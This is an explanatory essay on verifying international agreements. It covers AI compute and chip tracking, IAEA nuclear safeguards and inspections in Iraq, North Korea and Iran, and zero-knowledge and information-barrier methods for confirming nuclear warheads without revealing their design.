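Technical proof can show which computation ran, and sometimes where, but not that the result is safe. FlashProve would work just as well for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. Baker and colleagues accept that even a perfectly verified rule, such as a limit on training compute or on a test score, may not prevent the harm it was meant to. Cotra's complaint that there are no settled methods for judging AI systems therefore applies here too.

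Hidden data centres are the larger problem for a treaty. A country could let inspectors verify every calculation in its declared data centres and train a forbidden model elsewhere, much as a state might enrich uranium at an undeclared site. The June design leaves hidden data centres out of scope, and one reader objected that it needs at least a chip-tracking system that both sides trust. The author agreed that the problem was very important but thought the solution was more political than technical.

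Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors have few places to watch. They could also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This is possible now if governments allow it, and Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Tracking would work less well for chips sold before it began. Better algorithms would also make each missing chip more useful, and developers may be able to spread one training run across many small sites.

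Satellites and spies can help find large sites. Using them brings back trust in people, but each government would be trusting its own. Whistleblowers could reveal a secret project that no sensor was near enough to detect, and the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists their protection alongside audits, software and hardware as a way to verify AI. They are most likely to come forward in countries where it is safe, which would put a more open country at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues have looked at ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but it's hard to see how outsiders could guarantee the safety of an engineer in a secret military laboratory.

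Most of these measures would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors or equipment to some of their most valuable buildings. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop of about 40 people on verifying AI treaties, cites remarks by Amodei and by China's Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as reasons for urgency. The furthest the two governments have got is a hotline for AI incidents, in September 2026. A government that receives a warning through the hotline still has to decide whether to believe it.

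## Can inspectors with limited access catch concealment?

A state can cheat on its nuclear obligations by taking material from its declared stocks or by producing material at a site that inspectors don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed its original inspections to detect the removal of declared material, and they do this well except in plants that process very large amounts of plutonium. The agency learned in 1991 how easily it could miss a hidden programme, and it still depends heavily on outside information to find one.

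### Accounting for declared material

Most states have an agreement with the IAEA that covers all their peaceful nuclear material. Each plant has to list what it holds. The list includes the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the list with the plant's records, count the items and measure some of them. They also check whether the stock at the start of the period, plus what arrived, minus what left, equals the stock at the end. Any difference is called material unaccounted for.

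A few missing grams matter much less than a few missing kilograms, so the agency needs a threshold. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The plutonium threshold leaves little margin, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

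How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could use it in a bomb. The agency estimates that plutonium metal could become bomb components in 7 to 10 days and that low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months, so inspectors need to check plutonium more often.

Inspectors can't remeasure everything on each visit, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If a seal is intact and the recordings show that nobody moved the container, the last measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. When it breaks, because a camera fails or a state keeps inspectors out, someone has to measure the material again.

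The IAEA plans for operators who might fill containers with dummy material, falsify records, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can defeat borrowing by visiting both plants at once. At some fuel factories, they also make random inspections at short notice, after the operator has sent its production data to an electronic mailbox. The operator cannot change its account once it learns what the inspectors will check, like a developer that has published hashes of its records.

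### How many items to measure

Suppose a storeroom contains 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty 8 of them to get a significant quantity, but inspectors only need to find one empty can to know that something is wrong.

Let N be the number of cans, d the number that the state has emptied and n the number that inspectors measure at random. Any one empty can escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the agency is willing to accept a probability β of missing them all, it can set the two equal and solve for n:

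n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose 8 of 200 cans are empty and inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all 8. Then β^(1/d) is about 0.75, and the formula gives a sample of 50.02 cans. The agency's rule rounds this up to 51, although an exact calculation shows that 50 are enough.

The 10% is the agency's usual standard for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, according to *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), from a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course. For less dangerous material, the agency accepts a 50% chance of missing a diversion. Geist's example is a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A state would have to take 15 assemblies to get 75 kg, and inspectors who measured five would have an even chance of noticing. This is a modest standard, but the state would still have to enrich the uranium, and inspectors would probably return before it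 had finished.

Inspectors have to measure more cans as the store grows, because a bomb needs the same 8 kg however much plutonium a state owns. If the store held 2,000 cans, they would have to measure about 500 to have the same chance of finding one of the 8 empty ones. If an AI developer falsifies a fixed share of its computing records, the number of spot checks needed does not grow in this way with the number of records.

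A state could hide the theft better by taking a little plutonium from many cans. If it removed 100 g from each of 80 cans, inspectors would need only six measurements under the formula, but their instrument would have to detect that a tenth of a can's plutonium was missing. Inspectors therefore combine several methods. A quick radiation reading shows whether a can contains any nuclear material, a slower one can reveal a shortfall of a few per cent, and laboratory analysis of a small sample can detect a difference of less than 1%.

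### When the error is bigger than a bomb

These methods work much less well in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. The material flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so inspectors have to estimate how much there is.

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the yearly plutonium balance has a standard error of 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Suppose the agency sets its alarm so that a plant with no plutonium missing would trigger it by chance one year in 20. A thief who took 8 kg during the year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. The chance would reach 95% only if the thief took about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

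The IAEA acknowledges that it is unlikely to detect this kind of theft when a plant handles very large quantities or measures them poorly. Plutonium can also appear to be missing when none has been stolen. In 2003 Japan reported that its smaller plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than it should have (about 3%). Officials attributed much of the gap to plutonium lost in waste and to overestimates of how much the fuel had contained, and the IAEA found no sign of diversion.

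Inspectors can reduce the problem by calculating the balance more often, following trends over several years and staying at the plant continuously. A thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras and radiation detectors. These measures give a large plant some protection, though its security depends more on watching the exits than on the accounts.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors check the reactor fuel at its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha. They repeatedly and correctly reported that all of it was there. But Iraq was also running a large secret programme to make highly enriched uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. One of its methods used huge electromagnets, a technique from the 1940s that most experts thought obsolete. On routine inspections, the IAEA could go only to agreed points to check declared material,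 so inspectors did not enter the buildings where the secret work was done.

The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq still tried to hide the evidence. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the electromagnetic equipment away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, another team in Baghdad found documents about the weapons programme, and Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them leaving with the papers.

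After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors confirmed in November that the fuel was still there, and the war stopped Iraq before it could finish. The fuel accounts were correct throughout, but inspectors could not tell from them what Iraq intended to do with the fuel.

Better sampling would not have helped inspectors find Iraq's secret equipment. The formula gives the number of items on a list that they have to measure, and this equipment was not on any list.

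North Korea was a more encouraging case. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA analysed samples from the plant and found signs that North Korea had done so several times. Satellite images from the United States pointed to two sites where it might have hidden the resulting waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which its agreements allow when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. With limited access, inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they could not find out how much plutonium North Korea had.

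### Checking that a declaration is complete

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of its measures used powers the agency already had, and others needed new agreements with states.

Swipe sampling turned out to be one of the most useful inspection methods. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cloth, and a laboratory examines individual particles from it that are a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The particles show the uranium's level of enrichment. Inspectors work in pairs to avoid contaminating the samples, and they can swipe their own hands and clothes before entering to show that they did not bring the particles with them.

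These traces are hard to remove. In 2003 Iran let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, only after substantially renovating the building. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted it had used the workshop to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But a particle does not show who enriched it. Some of the highly enriched uranium probably arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, and the agency spent years sorting out the explanations.

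The agency also collects information about states from other sources. Krawec describes an internal database that gathers news, scientific papers, commercial announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to check. Member states can also pass on intelligence about one another. The agency will question a country that buys specialised pumps but declares no plant that needs them.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its main agreement. The protocol's most important articles expand what a state must declare and where inspectors may go, but each article has limits.

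| Article | What it requires or allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The state declares nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, all buildings on nuclear sites, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and trade in certain equipment | The state writes the declaration |
| 4 | Inspectors get access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for places on a site they are already visiting | They may not check every declaration systematically |
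| 5 | They can visit any place on a nuclear site, resolve questions at other declared locations and take samples at any location they specify | Away from nuclear sites, a state that cannot give access may offer another way to answer the question |
| 6 | They can look around, take samples, measure radiation, apply seals and read relevant records | The permitted activities depend on the location |
| 7 | The state can ask for managed access to protect sensitive information | Inspectors must still be able to do what they need to answer the question |
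| 9 | They can sample air, water and soil over a wide area | The board must approve the method first |
| 15 | The agency must protect commercial, industrial and other secrets | The board approves and reviews the rules |

Under Article 5, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They would still have needed a reason to look for Iraq's secret sites elsewhere.

### Managed access and challenge inspections

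A state can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The state might cover a machine, remove documents or choose the route that inspectors take through a building. The IAEA decides whether it has seen enough to give credible assurance, so a state that hides too much will not get a favorable conclusion.

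Inspectors can find out whether a centrifuge plant has diverted uranium or enriched it beyond the declared level, and they can do so without learning how the centrifuges work. The design of a centrifuge is commercially valuable and would help another country make weapons. Under an arrangement older than the Additional Protocol, inspectors can still enter the centrifuge halls at short notice in plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. There they look at the equipment, measure radiation, take swipes and apply seals. Inspecting a nuclear warhead is harder, because the measurement itself can reveal secrets about its design.

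The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors a stronger right of entry. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspectors then give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive.

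Much as under managed access, the inspected state may protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers, and restricting chemical analysis to tests for particular banned substances. It may also ask inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means. It can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the area they asked to see. That is long enough to move a small laboratory, although the inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time.

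No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria, where the convention's experts doubted for years that the government had declared all its chemical weapons. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly, may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency itself asks for access, often routinely, so a visit is less of an accusation. This power has therefore proved more useful than challenge inspections, even though it is weaker, and nobody knows how well a challenge inspection would work.

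### Who sees what

The IAEA's standard agreement with states requires the agency to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. Only staff who need a state's detailed declarations should see them. The agency may give its board some of this information where necessary, but it needs the consent of the board and the states concerned to publish even a summary. A state can also reject a particular inspector, which protects it from suspected spies but gives it some influence over who inspects it.

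The Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries, receives a confidential yearly report on safeguards and separate reports on difficult cases such as Iran. The public gets a much shorter Safeguards Statement, which sorts countries into groups and gives the agency's conclusion for each.

The best result a state can receive is the "broader conclusion" that all of its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To receive it, the state must have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency must have found no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency is judging the available evidence, so the conclusion does not prove that nothing is hidden.

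For 2024, the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it had not finished assessing whether they had anything undeclared. According to a 2025 IAEA report, the agency has also stopped drawing any conclusion for some states that have little nuclear material and still use an outdated agreement, because the old text limits its access too much.

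Even a cooperative state may not receive the broader conclusion, which is the best result. The EU told the board that the agency had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because circumstances beyond Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found nothing to suggest that Ukraine was making weapons. Readers of the statement can therefore distinguish a state that inspectors suspect from one they could not fully check, although they cannot see the evidence for either judgement.

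### Leaks and accusations of spying

Inspectors need intelligence to find hidden sites, but a state has good reason to fear inspectors who work closely with its enemies' spies. The UN Special Commission, which looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles in the 1990s, borrowed most of its staff from governments. Iraq accused it of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to listen to Iraqi security communications. The inspectors had left before the American and British air strikes of December 1998, and the commission never returned. The body that replaced it employed its inspectors directly as UN staff.

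Iranian officials have for years accused the IAEA of exposing scientists who were later assassinated, though nobody has proved this publicly. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, stressing that the agency must keep its work confidential and not let anyone misuse the information.

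This argument is convenient for a state that doesn't want inspectors to return, but it isn't absurd. The exact location of a uranium stockpile is useful both to inspectors and to anyone planning to bomb it. Iran can reasonably point out that Israel and the United States have bombed its declared sites.

The agency's reports on Iran also reach the public quickly. In June 2026 the agency marked one "for official use only", and the board released it six days later. Journalists saw the November report on the day the agency sent it to governments. Such leaks help the public understand the case, but they give other states another reason to doubt that their secrets are safe.

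### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran had reduced inspectors' access before the war. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors also lost access that month to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

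That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

At the start of the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from operating records. Inspectors have not measured the stockpile since the strikes began. It contained as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

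Access improved briefly in the autumn. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). But Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones, and the day after Grossi spoke, it ended its agreement with the agency on how to resume inspections. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to resume after a preliminary agreement to end the war.

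*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only Iran's undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Iran says it cannot discuss wider inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks. Four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

Iran has declared its enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors know little more about it than they would about a secret one. In its November report, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

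Satellite images fill some of the gap. In February 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles carried. Images from March showed new damage at Iran's Natanz enrichment site.

The agency can therefore still report what Iran had in June 2025, what satellite images have shown since, and what it found at Bushehr, but not how much enriched uranium Iran has now, where it is, or whether Iran is enriching more. It also cannot say that Iran has diverted any. This uncertainty may be nearly as dangerous as bad news for a government deciding whether to negotiate or attack.

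Even with renewed access, inspectors might be unable to account for all of Iran's uranium. They could measure what Iran showed them, but if some were missing, Iran could say that it was buried under a bombed building. Centrifuges would be even harder to account for. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops for more than five years, so they cannot know how many centrifuges Iran has made, and counting the ones it chose to show them would not reveal how many it had kept back.

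### Who finds hidden programmes

The best-known cases of nuclear concealment suggest that inspectors are better at investigating a suspicion than at being the first to have one.

| State | What it hid | First strong clue | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Uranium enrichment by several methods | Intelligence and a defector, after Iraq's defeat | Equipment and documents, found with very wide access |
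| North Korea, 1992 | Repeated separation of plutonium | Inspectors' own samples | Proof that the declaration was false |
| Iran, 2002 | Centrifuge development and a large plant at Natanz | An Iranian exile group | Swipes that led Iran to admit secret tests |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and bomb designs bought abroad | Western intelligence, then Libya's confession | A check of what Libya had given up |
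| South Korea, 2004 | Small laboratory experiments | Its own declaration under the Additional Protocol | Confirmation that the amounts were tiny |
| Syria, 2008 | A reactor that Israel had bombed the year before | American intelligence | Uranium particles at the site |

Outsiders provided the first strong clue in four of the six cases. The agency had weaker powers in most of these countries than the Additional Protocol would have given it, so the record may understate what inspectors can do now. But the record leaves out any programme that nobody has found. It also omits governments that decided not to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them, and this deterrence is the main purpose of safeguards.

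Inspectors did best when a state had made a specific claim and they could collect physical evidence that the state could not easily clean up. In North Korea, they exposed a lie by comparing the state's declaration about its plutonium with a laboratory result. South Korea's case suggests that requiring states to declare more can bring out information even before inspectors ask for it, because governments worry that an omission will be discovered later.

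To find an undeclared site, inspectors also need a lead from a satellite, a spy, a defector or a trade record, and the right to follow it before the state can move the evidence. They must be willing to withhold a favorable conclusion when a state refuses access. The IAEA did this with North Korea and has done it with Iran, but it could not force either state to let inspectors in.

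## Can a device confirm a secret without revealing it?

The IAEA's inspectors can weigh the uranium in a civilian plant because its weight is not secret from them, but the measurements that would show that a nuclear warhead is real may be secret. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, so it is a good test of whether a device could replace trust in people. Several laboratories have built devices that work, but no treaty has used one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

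Suppose two countries agree to dismantle 500 warheads each. Each will want to know that the sealed containers entering the other's dismantling plant don't hold dummies. Inspectors could pass a beam of neutrons through a container to make an image, similar to an X-ray, but the image would show the shape and arrangement of the parts. They could also measure the gamma rays from the plutonium, but these would reveal its mix of isotopes. The warhead's design and its isotopic mix may both be secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make nuclear weapons, and Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this covers help to the IAEA too. Under that interpretation, a government could not hand over the raw measurements even if it trusted the inspectors.

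### How New START avoided the problem

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side declared how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had at each base, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base they chose a missile, and the inspected country showed them the covered objects on the missile's front end. The inspectors counted the objects and compared the number with the declaration.

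Inspectors did not test whether a covered object was a warhead. Under this kind of treaty they didn't need to, because a state that wants to exceed a limit will hide warheads and gains nothing by passing off dummies as real ones. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector, and a normal reading revealed no secrets.

A state that gets credit for destroying warheads has a reason to make dummy warheads. Counting missiles also leaves out warheads in storage. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, expect that future treaties may limit all of a country's warheads, which would require inspectors to examine individual weapons.

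### Attributes and templates

Inspectors can examine a weapon by checking a few agreed properties, called attributes. A Russian device called AVNG checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether it had less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons. The thresholds are not secret, and the inspector learns only whether the object passes.

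The host also knows the thresholds, so it can work out exactly which diversions will escape notice, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium, for example, the host could present 2.1 kg in a container and keep the rest. Designers can add attributes, such as symmetry or the presence of explosives, but each one reveals a little more about the weapon.

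The other approach is to compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as real, often called the template or "golden warhead". This makes cheating harder, because a fake has to resemble the real thing in every way the instrument can measure. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that a system from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, needs only 16 numbers from an object's gamma rays to make the comparison. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas had used its predecessor since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. Another American system told apart 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test.

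In these cases Americans were checking American weapons, so they already knew the reference was genuine. A foreign inspector would have to confirm that it was. The usual suggestion is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector has chosen, because a country is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on for its defence. Both sides would then have to guard the reference warhead, or a secret record of its measurements, for as long as the treaty lasted.

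### Information barriers

The device has to measure something secret, whether it uses attributes or a template. An information barrier processes the measurement inside a sealed system and shows only yes or no, for example with a green or red light.

The host fears that the device will leak secrets, perhaps through a faint radio signal or unerased memory. The inspector fears a hidden switch that turns on the green light even when the item is a dummy. The host has more opportunity to tamper with the device, since it will probably stay in the host's building between visits. Taking it apart after a measurement would help the inspector detect tampering, but by then it may contain the host's secrets.

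Engineers have tried to make the devices easier to trust. One American team bought ordinary commercial parts without telling the sellers what they were for, and chose among them at random, so nobody could know which ones to sabotage. Others kept the electronics as simple as possible. These precautions reduce the risk of sabotage, but each side still has to satisfy itself about every component and line of code.

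### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency to permanently monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. According to Shea, who ran the agency's office for this Trilateral Initiative, the three parties considered tracking warheads from the moment they left their missiles, but settled on monitoring plutonium in secret shapes without trying to show that it had come from a warhead. This made the task much easier, but it also meant that the scheme could not have proved that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

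The experts first looked for an instrument that could make unrestricted measurements but could not pick up a secret. They found none, so they agreed to measure attributes behind information barriers. Inspectors would watch each container enter the measuring system, check its tag and seal, and see whether the contents passed.

By November 2001 Russia and the United States had nearly agreed on a model contract with the agency and had broadly settled how to begin at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. But the new Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project. They decided to "call it a success, and walk away", Shea wrote in a later conference summary.

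The project's final report said its working group had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This was somewhat generous, because the Russian laboratory had not finished building AVNG. With American help, it completed the device and demonstrated it on several kilograms of plutonium in June 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. Yan and Glaser add that Russia decided to store plutonium at Mayak only after converting it to a form that was no longer secret, which removed the need for an information barrier there. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model contract could still be the basis for an agreement.

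### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country had dismantled some of its weapons. Confidence was hard to build, even though the two countries are allies and both wanted the project to succeed. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, in which Norwegians played the inspectors and British staff played the hosts.

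The hosts had instructions to put security first and to wait for the inspectors to ask for things. They withheld the building's plans, and their vague descriptions left the inspectors confused about what the building was for. The inspectors could not identify routes someone might use to remove material. The hosts also would not explain how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors wondered whether the hosts could fake the measurement, and they left without a plan for using the detector. A perfect information barrier would not have removed these doubts, because they were mostly about the building and the container.

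Norway and the United Kingdom also built an information barrier, a light, battery-powered device that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. They wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. In 2012 they tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of a few hundred grams of plutonium, and then made it more accurate. By 2015 it worked in a laboratory, but they called it a research tool and said that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. One open question was how to interpret a pass or a fail when nobody could tell the inspector what was in the container.

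An American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 similarly showed how easily the participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### A measurement with nothing to hide

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a design in *Nature* that needs no information barrier. It borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, as FlashProve does for AI models, but implements it with neutrons instead of mathematics. The inspector can read every number, because a genuine warhead produces only numbers the inspector already knows.

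The design uses detectors with no electronics for anyone to tamper with. Each is a tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, which stays there for someone to count. A detector can therefore start an inspection with bubbles already in it, known as a preload. With one reference warhead and one item to test, an inspection works like this:

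1. The two sides agree on a total, here 5,000 bubbles. This is roughly what a detector would record if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. The inspector announces the angle of the containers and the positions of the detectors. The host knows how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position.
3. The host secretly preloads two identical sets of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 2,000 bubbles at some position, the detectors for that position get about 3,000. The host covers them so that nobody can see the preload.
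4. The inspector decides which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item.
5. The host exposes both objects to the neutrons. If both are genuine, the beam adds about 2,000 bubbles to the 3,000 already there, and every other detector also ends up with about 5,000.
6. The two sides count the bubbles together.

Neutrons arrive at random, so the counts will not be exactly 5,000. The normal scatter (one standard deviation) is the square root of the total, or about 71. If the host has removed some material from the test item, extra neutrons will get through and might make 2,300 bubbles where there should be 2,000. The detector will then show about 5,300, which is 300 too many and more than four times the normal scatter.

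The inspector has to allow for the number of detectors. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) models an array of 367. With a genuine item, about 17 detectors would miss the agreed total of 5,000 by more than twice the normal scatter, just by chance. But there is less than a 1% chance that any detector would miss it by 300 or more.

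The scatter could reveal the secret if every preload were exactly 3,000. Only the 2,000 bubbles from the beam would then vary, and the scatter would be about 45. An inspector who measured this over many tests could square it and recover the 2,000. The host therefore has to make the preload vary at random too, which happens if it uses a neutron source to create the bubbles. The scatter of the total is then about 71 whatever the warhead contains.

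### Why the inspector chooses

A host with a fake warhead could prepare one set of detectors to match the real reference and another to match the fake. If the host also chose which set to use on each object, every detector would show about 5,000 and the fake would pass. The inspector makes that choice, so the host has only a 50% chance of getting the pairing it needs. With the wrong pairing, both objects give wrong counts.

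A cheating host has to be lucky every time the two sides repeat the test with new preloads. Its chance of success is 1 in 32 after five rounds and about 1 in 1,000 after ten. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

Testing more items at once is quicker. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates the odds for one reference item and nine test items. If the host prepares nine fakes with matching preloads, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector's random choice pairs them all correctly. If the instrument also misses a wrong pairing 10% of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19%. Five independent rounds would reduce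 it to about 1 in 4,000.

This kind of proof convinces the inspector, who knows that the choices were random. Other governments and the public were not there, so they have to trust that the inspector didn't agree the choices with the host beforehand. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, observe that cryptographers often want a proof that nobody can pass on, whereas parties to a treaty usually want to convince others as well.

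### When an honest test fails

Marleau and colleagues reported the views of a panel, mostly from Sandia, that examined the *Nature* design in September 2014. The panel liked letting the inspector choose at the last minute and thought this could be useful with other kinds of detector too. Its main objection was that the test shows only that the objects are the same. If the reference and all the test items were identical empty boxes, the items would all pass. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to believe that the reference is a warhead, and someone has to keep watch over it from the day it leaves its missile.

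A failed test can also reveal the secret. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detector in the example would show its preload of 3,000, and the inspector could subtract this from 5,000 to learn what a real warhead lets through. Smaller mistakes leak less. If the container is slightly misaligned, the edges of the parts inside will show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. Even errors too small to fail a single test could gradually reveal the design over many inspections.

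This is a serious weakness, because an inspector will want to see the equipment reject a fake before relying on it. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector would see a wrong count but not where it came from. Glaser and Goldston proposed photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host would check the detectors in private for mistakes, and the inspector could later use the photographs to confirm that the host had not altered the detectors. But a host that checks first can also refuse to release a bad result, and the inspector would not know whether it was hiding a secret or a fake.

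### What the experiments found

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes as the "warhead", with seven bubble detectors behind it. They tested an identical arrangement and four altered ones, exposing each ten times for about four minutes. The combined total for each detector should have been 1,191 bubbles.

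| Item tested | Chance that a genuine item would differ at least this much |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily caught the larger changes. Whether it caught the aluminium cube depends on the threshold the two sides agreed on. If they accepted that 5% of genuine items would be rejected, this item would fail. If they accepted only 1%, it would pass. More bubbles or more rounds would better distinguish altered items from genuine ones, but inspections would take longer.

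The experiment was a good first demonstration, but it used no nuclear material and only one angle and one neutron energy. It also had a small secrecy flaw, because the host had measured the reference only ten times and the preloads were therefore slightly wrong. An inspector who tested many genuine items could have learned something from the errors. Philippe and colleagues say that longer measurements of the reference would fix this.

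A fake warhead might have the right shape but contain a cheaper isotope. Glaser and Goldston's simulations suggest that slower neutrons would help detect this, since they can distinguish a sphere of weapons plutonium from one with less plutonium-239. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes another method that uses high-energy X-rays, which each isotope re-emits at characteristic energies. The host hides the warhead's composition by adding a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts unknown to the inspector, who compares the combined signal with that of a reference. The experiment distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes, though it too used no real weapon.

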